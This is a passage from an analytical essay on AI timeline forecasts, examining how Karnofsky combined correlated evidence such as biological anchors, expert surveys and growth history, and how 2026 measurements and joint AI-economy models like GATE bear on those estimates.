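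### How Karnofsky reached two thirds

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky writes that his beliefs about the dates are "largely based on" Cotra's analysis. He would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and on most topics he would translate that surprise into a 60-65% chance that it will have. He lowers the figure to about 50% on this topic because he sees a "significant though not overwhelming" burden of proof.

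That discount divides the odds of his estimate by between 1.5 and 1.9. Going from Cotra's 80% for 2100 to two thirds divides the odds by about the same factor, 2, although he describes that step in less detail.

His reasons for 2060 are that developers should by then be able to afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and that they will have had forty years to solve other problems. He does not mention the survey or the long-run growth record. Karnofsky suspects that Cotra's method is more likely to give dates that are too late than too early. But he prefers to be cautious, again because of the burden of proof, so his figures end up close to hers.

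Growth evidence can affect an estimate reached this way only by changing the size of the discount. He would presumably have lowered Cotra's figure further if economic history had given a strong reason to expect steady growth, but the history is mixed. This limits the harm from double counting, since removing the discount entirely would only return the estimate to Cotra's figure. There would be no such limit if he had multiplied by a new ratio for each report.

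### The weights he left out

In June 2022, Vasco Grilo and Simon Holm published *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, an exercise in looking for faults in Karnofsky's argument. It concludes that his estimate is consistent with the survey, biological anchors and semi-informative priors. Of the nine pieces in his table, only these three gave probabilities for the date of AI, so the exercise didn't test what growth contributed.

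Grilo and Holm fitted a curve to each forecast's figures for 2036 and 2100. They averaged the curves, giving more weight to forecasts that spread their probability over a narrower range of dates. Cotra's biological anchors forecast received 65% of the weight, the survey 30% and semi-informative priors 5%. The average gave a 74% probability of transformative AI by 2100, somewhat above Karnofsky's two thirds, and about 40% by 2060, somewhat below his 50%. The gap for 2060 comes mostly from the fitted curves. Cotra's median was 2050, but the curve fitted to her forecast puts only about 40% of the probability before 2060. Applying the same weights to the original figures gives about 48% by 2060.

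These weights reward a forecast for being confident. They don't measure how reliable its method is or how much it shares with the others.

Grilo and Holm also tried a formula meant for independent estimates. Compared with the plain average, it lowered the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 19% to 8% and by 2060 from 39% to 27%, but raised the chance by 2100 from 74% to 77%. The chance of it arriving between 2060 and 2100 therefore rose from 35% to 50%. Treating overlapping forecasts as independent can make the date look much more certain than it is, even when the probability for the century barely changes.

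They asked Karnofsky to explain how he had derived his figures, for example by stating the weight he gave to each source. Seven months earlier he had said that he relied largely on biological anchors, but he gave no weights. Readers can't work them out from his final figure, because very different weights can produce it. The average comes to two thirds with 78% of the weight on biological anchors, 22% on semi-informative priors and none on the survey, and also with about 93% on the survey, 7% on the priors and none on biological anchors. Someone who later lost confidence in the survey would want to know which weighting was closer to Karnofsky's.

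### Where a sceptic starts

Growth evidence matters most to readers who think transformative AI is very unlikely before they look at any forecast of it. Suppose the evidence from biological anchors has the likelihood ratio of 16 calculated above. A reader who starts with a probability of 10% then reaches 64%, but a sceptic who starts at 1% reaches only 14%, and one who starts at 1 in 1,000 reaches less than 2%.

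Karnofsky discusses a starting point this low for a related claim, that this is the most important century in history. If humanity has a 10% chance of launching a stable galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries, the chance that it does so in any given century is about 1 in 1,000. He puts the chance that this century is the most important, in one sense or another, at 15-30%. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 15% requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 176, far more than the 16 for biological anchors. He gives several reasons to think this century is unusual, but he doesn't say how much each should raise the probability.

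Overlap between the AI forecasts also matters more for a sceptic than for a reader who already finds the idea plausible. If the survey and biological anchors have the ratios of 9.3 and 16, treating them as independent raises a starting probability of 1% to 60%, but assuming a correlation of 0.6 raises it only to 19%. For someone who starts at 20%, the same correction lowers the result from 97% to 85%.

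Economic history could persuade a sceptic to start higher than 1%. If the sceptic chose 1% because they believe the world never changes so fast, the industrial revolution is a good reason to give up that belief. They might then start at 10%, which multiplies the odds by 11. But someone who chose 1% because they doubt machine learning has no reason to raise it, because the growth record does not address those doubts.

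Semi-informative priors are another way to choose a starting probability. A reader who has already moved from 1% to 10% because economic transformations have happened before can't use Davidson's reference class of transformative technologies to move again for the same reason. Multiplying the odds by 11 a second time would raise the starting probability to 55%, and biological anchors would then raise it to 95% instead of 64%. Davidson's other grounds, such as how often ambitious research succeeds, are new to this reader and could justify some further increase. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to choose one starting probability after considering both reports.

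Karnofsky seems to have done something like this. He observes that Davidson's probabilities are lower than his own, "but not much lower", and concludes that the remaining burden of proof isn't enormous. That is fair for 2036, where Davidson's 8% is close to Karnofsky's 10%. For 2100, moving from Davidson's 20% to Karnofsky's two thirds takes a likelihood ratio of 8.

### Removing one line at a time

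The survey and biological anchors are each complete forecasts, so dropping either seems to matter little. Without the survey, biological anchors still gives an 80% chance by 2100, and without biological anchors, the survey still gives 70%. But Karnofsky himself calls the survey "potentially not very informative", and he cites another of its results that fits his argument badly. The median respondent expected machines to be able to automate AI research in about 2104, more than forty years after the median date for machines that could do every task. Karnofsky is writing about AI that can automate science, so the date for AI research is arguably more relevant, and it implies slightly less than a 50% chance by 2100.

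A fairer test uses a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the survey, the illustrative value for answers that depend heavily on the wording. The table below keeps the ratio of 16 for biological anchors and, for simplicity, treats the survey and biological anchors as independent. It makes no deduction for the burden of proof, so the result with no evidence removed is higher than Karnofsky's.

| Line removed | Starting probability | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
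|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 86% |
| Survey | 20% | 80% |
| Biological anchors | 20% | 27% |
| Semi-informative priors | between 1% and 10% | between 20% and 73% |
| Economic growth | 20% | 86% |

The case depends mostly on biological anchors. Without them, someone could reach two thirds only by trusting the survey much more than Karnofsky did. His 2016 estimate of at least 10% by 2036 doesn't depend on them, because he made it before Cotra wrote her report. For that estimate, he relied mostly on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other researchers listed the main unsolved problems in AI, and the group's combined judgement pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

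Removing growth changes nothing in this table because Davidson's priors already supply the starting probability. Without those priors, growth matters again, and the result is 20% if economic history leaves a sceptic at 1% and 73% if it moves the sceptic to 10%. Either line of evidence can therefore replace the other, which is good protection if one turns out to be wrong, but a reader who has accepted one gains much less from the other.

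If Karnofsky removed the growth reports, he would lose a numerical estimate, his only detailed reply to the objection that the world doesn't change that fast, and his only support for Cotra's premise that capable AI would speed up growth about tenfold.

### When a shared premise is false

Several lines of evidence can depend on the same premise, so denying a premise is a harsher test than removing one report. The next table lists five premises that the case depends on.

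| Premise denied | What it damages | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Computation keeps getting cheaper for decades | Biological anchors, one version of the priors, and the AI forecasts in Davidson's growth report | Priors that count only years, Roodman's curve, and part of the survey |
| Training can teach an AI the hardest human tasks | Most of the biological anchors | The evolution anchor, the priors that count only years, Roodman's curve |
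| AI that can replace workers causes explosive growth | Cotra's forecast as she defined it, and Davidson's probability of explosive growth | Forecasts of what AI will be able to do |
| Growth accelerated over thousands of years | The projections by Roodman and Hanson | The survey, biological anchors and most of the priors |
| Science and industry continue without a major disruption | Every line | Little or nothing |

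Falling prices matter so much because the most demanding requirements were far too expensive to meet in 2021. Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain, on tasks that take days to months of thought per attempt, would then have cost about a million trillion dollars. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and better algorithms halve the amount needed every three years, in line with Cotra's assumptions, the cost falls to $1 trillion in about 2048. If both kinds of progress stopped in 2040, it would stay at about $64 trillion, three times American GDP in 2020. Transformative AI could still arrive if shorter tasks were enough to train it, but Karnofsky's confidence about 2100 depends on having enough computation to cover most of the plausible range of requirements, and there would no longer be enough.

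Critics more often deny that training can teach a machine everything people do, and argue that human reasoning needs a fundamentally new approach. Karnofsky replies that this approach would have to elude researchers for decades, while money and talent probably flowed into the search for it. He also argues that a process that repeated the computation of natural selection should be able to find whatever is special about human brains. The evolution anchor, which is based on that computation, alone gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. His reply has some force, but the evolution anchor requires even more computation than the others, so it can't support the forecast if computing prices stop falling.

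According to Epoch AI, Cotra's figures already include a 10% allowance for a mistake common to all her anchors. If that 10% contributes nothing before 2100, the anchors must give a probability of about 89% to produce her overall 80%. A reader who thinks the chance of a shared mistake is 40% should therefore lower Cotra's 80% to about 53%. The other lines of evidence couldn't bring it back to 80% unless they included information about how much computation AI needs.

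If AI would not cause explosive growth, Karnofsky's two-thirds probability would mostly stand, because he defines the relevant AI by its ability to automate science. But his reasons for caring about when that AI arrives would be weaker, because his argument that this could be the most important century requires AI to change the world far faster than previous technologies did.

The growth record contributes most clearly through the premise that growth accelerated over the long run. If that premise were false, the AI forecasts would hardly change, but a sceptic would have less reason to start above 1%.

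All the lines of evidence assume that society will continue doing research. Survey respondents were asked to suppose this, and Karnofsky writes that AI of this kind is "in a sense 'inevitable'" if advances in society and computing continue. His reason is that human brains are numerous and need no rare materials, so people should eventually be able to reproduce what brains do. If there were a 10% chance that war or some other disaster would stop this research for the rest of the century, and no forecast had allowed for it, even complete agreement among the forecasts couldn't justify a probability above 90%. The 75% for closely correlated forecasts would fall to about 68%, almost exactly Karnofsky's figure. He doesn't give this as his reason for choosing a lower number, but a modest allowance for this one shared assumption would be enough to account for it.

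### Was the estimate less secure than it seemed?

Counting evidence twice can make a forecaster too sure of an estimate without raising it. This may partly explain why Karnofsky became more confident that this is the most important century after examining the many angles. For that hypothesis to hold, transformative AI must arrive (a two-thirds chance), it must soon lead to a world no longer run by people as we know them (at least 50%), and whatever runs that world must be able to build a lasting galactic civilisation (at least 50%). Multiplying the three gives at least about 17%.

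Karnofsky doesn't say how much more strongly he believes it, so nobody can check the size of the change. Some increase was reasonable, because the reports could have turned up a fatal objection and didn't.

Karnofsky's views on 2036 are better documented. In 2016 he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by then. He called that estimate only moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. Five years later, in the post on bounding timelines, he had little sympathy for anyone who said less than 10%. But Cotra thought anything from 2% to 45% could be defensible, and Davidson's estimates ran from 1% to 18%. Cotra and Davidson, who did the work he relied on, therefore accepted figures below 10% that he did not.

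He had other reasons for this lower limit. Some AI researchers he knew thought Cotra's larger training requirements were unnecessary. He also thought profitable AI products might attract more investment and speed up progress in ways she hadn't modelled. These are valid reasons, but they resemble the basis of his 2016 estimate, which was the judgement of researchers he knew. Amodei, one of the advisers behind that estimate, later advised Cotra too. If Amodei's views influenced both the estimate and her report, the report is a less independent check on the 10% than it appears.

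Karnofsky had also used growth history in his argument before the growth reports appeared. His 2016 post points out that the agricultural and industrial revolutions both happened within the last 10,000 years, and that each arguably made another such transition more likely. He used this to argue against setting the burden of proof too high. Roodman and Davidson later tested the idea with data and models, and their work should have changed his confidence in it only to the extent that it added to what he already believed. Treating their reports as entirely new evidence would count the two revolutions twice.

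For 2100 he was more cautious, and could sympathise with estimates from one third up to 80-90%, a wider range than Cotra's 60% to 90%. His ranges cover the opinions he found understandable and aren't formal confidence intervals. Even so, his range for 2060 started at 25%, while the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The median forecast from a group with a good record was therefore below the range he could easily understand, although this doesn't show that he was wrong.

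Karnofsky's best defence is that he used the reports for different purposes. He used biological anchors to estimate the date, the survey to check that researchers didn't flatly disagree, and growth and semi-informative priors to decide how sceptical to be at the start. His final estimate was also lower than the forecast he mainly relied on, which is a good answer to the charge that he raised his probability by counting overlapping evidence more than once.

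The defence explains his confidence less well. Open Philanthropy recommends approaching the question "from multiple angles", and Davidson's priors do offer a different angle from Cotra's model. But a reader of Karnofsky's table may take each angle as an independent reason for confidence. Davidson used some of Cotra's data, and he may have let in some of the group's existing opinions when he checked his inputs. The table doesn't show these connections, and Karnofsky published no weights that would let a reader correct for them.

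He could have avoided much of the doubt by recording his probability before and after each report. The closest thing to that record is his two estimates of the chance of transformative AI by 2036, which were at least 10% in 2016 and more than 10% in 2021. If both were exactly 10%, the average yearly chance rose from about 0.5% to 0.7%, because the same probability covered fifteen years instead of twenty. Such a small increase after five years of research gives no sign that he was adding up the reports as independent evidence.

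## Does growth evidence add anything once AI progress can be observed directly?

In 2021, Karnofsky had to estimate when transformative AI would arrive mostly from indirect evidence, such as the computing power of the brain and the history of the economy. By late 2026, researchers were testing AI systems on tasks that take people many hours, and AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their own research the systems did. Such direct evidence can make older, indirect evidence redundant even if it was sound.

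Suppose a town's new railway line has a 60% chance of opening on time if the builders have a full crew and a 10% chance if they don't. The builders have an 80% chance of hiring a full crew in an economic boom, but only a 30% chance in a slump. If the town knows only the state of the economy, it should put the chance of an on-time opening at 50% in a boom and 25% in a slump. But if someone visits the site and counts a full crew, the chance is 60% either way. Because the economy affects the opening only through the crew, the count screens off the economy, which means that once the town knows the count, news about the economy should not change its forecast.

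This works fully only if the count is accurate and the economy affects the opening only through the crew. If the visitor misjudges the crew one time in ten, a report of a full crew makes the chance 59% in a boom and 50% in a slump, so the economy still matters, but much less than before. The count is also no help in predicting whether the shops near the station will do well afterwards, which may depend on the economy too.

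Economic growth could affect when advanced AI arrives by paying for investment, researchers and computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects direct estimates of all three. The computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the world's AI computing capacity now grows about 3.3-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Someone who knows these figures learns almost nothing more about the resources going into AI from hearing that the world economy grew by 3% last year rather than 4%.

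These measurements describe the past, but future investment depends on what the economy can afford. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) starts its model of AI and the economy with about $200 billion a year of spending on AI computing and a world output of $110 trillion. If that spending doubled every year, it would equal the whole of world output in less than ten years if the economy grew by 3% a year, and in almost fifteen if it grew by 30%. Growth in spending must therefore slow well before then, a problem that Cunningham's co-author Basil Halperin calls running out of GDP. Economic growth affects when that slowdown happens.

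The long-run record adds little even here. Without advanced AI, most economists expect growth to stay near its recent rate, and modern data are enough to establish that rate. AI could raise the limit on spending by speeding up growth, but only once it is capable enough to speed up growth.

### What the direct measurements show

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures a model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, two of Anthropic's models. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by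 up to 20%.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The best-known measure of AI progress therefore now gave only a lower limit for the strongest models.

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167 according to Epoch's page on the model. The index still distinguishes the strongest models, but a one-point gain doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in useful work.

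The companies' own reports come closest to measuring the automation of research. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although these figures are based on ratings by its own models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

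Such figures are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers put the figure at between 1.4 and 2 times. Self-reports may also be unreliable, since a trial by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced programmers less productive in early 2025. Cunningham's team found no public data on how much the companies spend running AI systems for research.

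In the railway example, the town still had reason to follow news about the economy because the count was careless. Doubts about AI measurements give us much less reason to consult the growth record. They concern how far a model's test results carry over to real research, which world output in past centuries can't help us judge.

### What growth could still tell us

AI can become much more capable without much effect on the economy. A 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Someone who had followed only economic statistics would have missed most of the progress that METR and Epoch measured.

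Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the early arrival of advanced AI. But the executives' answers also show why progress in AI is not enough to establish whether explosive growth will follow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI systems improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. AI might soon surpass people at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, but progress slowly at work that is harder to check or for which there is little data. AI research would then accelerate while the economy grew much as before.

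A forecaster who knew exactly when AI would be able to do most work would still need to estimate what happens next, as Davidson does in giving a one-third chance that explosive growth would follow. His economic arguments remain useful for this question. Roodman's curve is much less useful because it doesn't describe how an economy responds to machines that can do only some of its work. Cotra's definition of transformative AI includes faster growth, so tests of AI systems alone can't show when AI will meet it.

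### Are the newer forecasts more independent?

Epoch's Direct Approach is an alternative to biological anchors that doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. It starts from the idea that an AI could replace a scientist if nobody could tell its work from the scientist's. Epoch asks how much text a judge would have to read to be 90% confident whether a person or a machine wrote it. It then uses scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, data and training, to estimate how much computation would make the machine's text practically indistinguishable from the person's.

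Epoch's Direct Approach avoids the risk of a mistake about the brain, but it and biological anchors could still be wrong for the same reason. Both assume that AI built with current methods will keep becoming more capable as developers use more computation, and both need a forecast of how much computation developers will be able to afford. If transformative AI instead needs a new idea that more computation cannot supply, both will give dates that are too early.

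Forecasts based on task horizons extend a trend in what AI systems have done, and don't need to estimate how much computation advanced AI requires. But the trend depended on rapid growth in computation, so extending it assumes that this growth will continue or that better algorithms will make up for any slowdown.

Many of these forecasts also use the same measurements. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague at the AI Futures Project put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. The UK AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic gave roughly four. Because all three estimates rely on METR's measurements, they will all be too optimistic for ordinary work if METR's tasks are easier for AI.

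An error in the estimated doubling time would soon matter. Going from tasks that take a person 16 hours to tasks that take a month, or about 160 working hours, requires a little over three doublings. That would take about 13 months at four months per doubling, and almost two years at seven.

The same people also appear more than once in the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues list Anthropic's findings in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, among the points in favour of a coming acceleration. They also list Clark's forecast of a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its successor without help. Clark knows the subject well, but he presumably considered those findings when he made the forecast.

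The newer forecasts are probably better informed than those of 2020 and 2021, but they aren't clearly more independent, since many rely on the same few measurements.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should be confident of a narrow range of dates for transformative AI, because well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and anyone sure of one view must think it very unlikely that any of the experts who disagree understands the question better. His median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now. His forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

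Ord also points out that forecasters known for a single early date often have broad distributions. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 until after 2050. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, one of the creators of GATE, gave very different medians for AI that could do almost all remote jobs, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Ord thinks it would be reasonable for a reader to combine the three distributions.

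He values the range of opinion partly because experts bring evidence and habits of thought from different fields. That reason is weaker when the experts share premises, and Kokotajlo derived his earlier forecasts from Cotra's model. A mixture of the experts' distributions would include their disagreements about the model's inputs but could leave out the chance that they are all wrong about something they have in common. Shared premises therefore strengthen his conclusion, because a reader who takes that chance seriously should have an even broader distribution than the mixture, with more probability on late dates if the doubtful premise is that scaling will continue.

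### Three models that join AI and growth

Some researchers have responded by putting AI and the economy in one model. Each premise then appears once, as in the railway model where the government's funding had its own probability.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson 2023) extends the biological anchors approach. In this framework, AI systems gain abilities continuously as developers use more computation and improve their algorithms. Davidson therefore needs to know both how much computation would automate all work and how much less would automate enough of it to matter. The framework's main output is the speed of the transition. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow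 within another year.

In GATE, AI spending buys computation and research, computation automates tasks, and automation raises output, some of which pays for more AI. The share of tasks that AI can do depends on the computation available, C:

share of tasks = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + G) / G

Here f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start, T is the computation needed to automate every task, and G is the number of orders of magnitude between the computation at which new automation begins and T. The formula applies only between those two points. If T is 10^36 FLOP, Davidson's median, and G is 4, new automation begins at 10^32 FLOP. At 10^34 FLOP, AI can do half of the tasks that were not automated at the start.

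The economic part of GATE shows why capable AI might not lead to explosive growth at once. Tasks in the model complement one another, so a shortage of one limits the value of the rest. If displaced workers can't move to other tasks, an unlimited supply of labour for half of all tasks raises the economy's combined labour input only 2.9-fold under the default setting, and automating 90% of tasks raises it about 35-fold. The gains are larger if displaced workers can move. GATE calculates yearly figures for automation, investment and world output, so its users don't have to combine an AI forecast with a separate growth forecast.

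GATE does not use the long-run growth record. It starts from the economy of about 2024, and most of its economic settings come from modern data. Its creators also left out the effect of AI on technology outside computing, which many economists consider important. Including it would often produce growth towards infinity, as in Roodman's equation, and their method can't easily handle that. They acknowledge that the omission may make GATE's growth forecasts too low.

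Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any more people or chips. The answer depends on a loop in which better AI adds to research effort, more research effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The estimate for the effect of algorithms on AI is 6.5, which means that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 0.065 points. The condition therefore holds if each extra point on the index adds at least 15% to research effort. Better algorithms would then raise the next model's score by about one more point, and the process could repeat.

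Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point added about 9%. At that rate, each point leads to only about 0.56 of another, so the acceleration fades. Cunningham's team concludes that AI progress is not yet sustaining itself but that the feedback loop seems to be getting stronger.

They also describe a version in which economic output pays for more chips and data. They don't calibrate it, partly because these larger feedback loops are slower, and they found little direct evidence on how much improvements in AI raise GDP. Output in this version can also mean one company's revenue, so a successful company could keep the loop going even if the wider economy barely changed.

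| Model | What enters | What comes out | Premise counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | Computation needed to automate all work, and how much less has a large effect | Speed of the transition from partial to full automation | The computation that AI needs |
| *GATE* | The same two quantities, plus output, workers, capital and research | Automation, investment and world output, year by year | How AI and the economy affect each other |
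| Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of algorithms and research effort, and their link to AI scores | Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration | How much better AI adds to research |

### What one wrong input does

In a joint model, a mistake can affect every result. Suppose full automation needs a thousand times more computation than a GATE user assumed. If each year computation grows fourfold and algorithms improve threefold, making up the difference takes almost three years. Full automation, the investment that follows it and any explosive growth would all come later. In 2021, the same mistake would have changed Cotra's dates but not Roodman's.

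Changing a single input can also reverse the model's conclusion. Cunningham's team used an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that algorithms improve threefold a year. In 2026, Ho estimated a tenfold yearly improvement across all stages of AI development. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the 15% threshold to about 7%. The estimated 9% would then exceed the threshold, and the model would imply that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. But if AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, each point on the index added about 4%, which is below both thresholds.

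The three models also share inputs and people. Davidson credits Kokotajlo with writing most of his post's section on the framework. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Epoch programmed Davidson's model and ran its simulations. Epoch later built GATE. GATE's idea of a gap between the first large effects of AI and full automation comes from Davidson, and the model uses Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation to set how much computation AI needs for the hardest tasks. Ho helped create GATE, and Cunningham's team uses both the estimate of algorithmic progress and the capabilities index from his research. If GATE gives early dates for both automation and explosive growth, those dates are two parts of one forecast, and an early date from Davidson's model would add only limited support.
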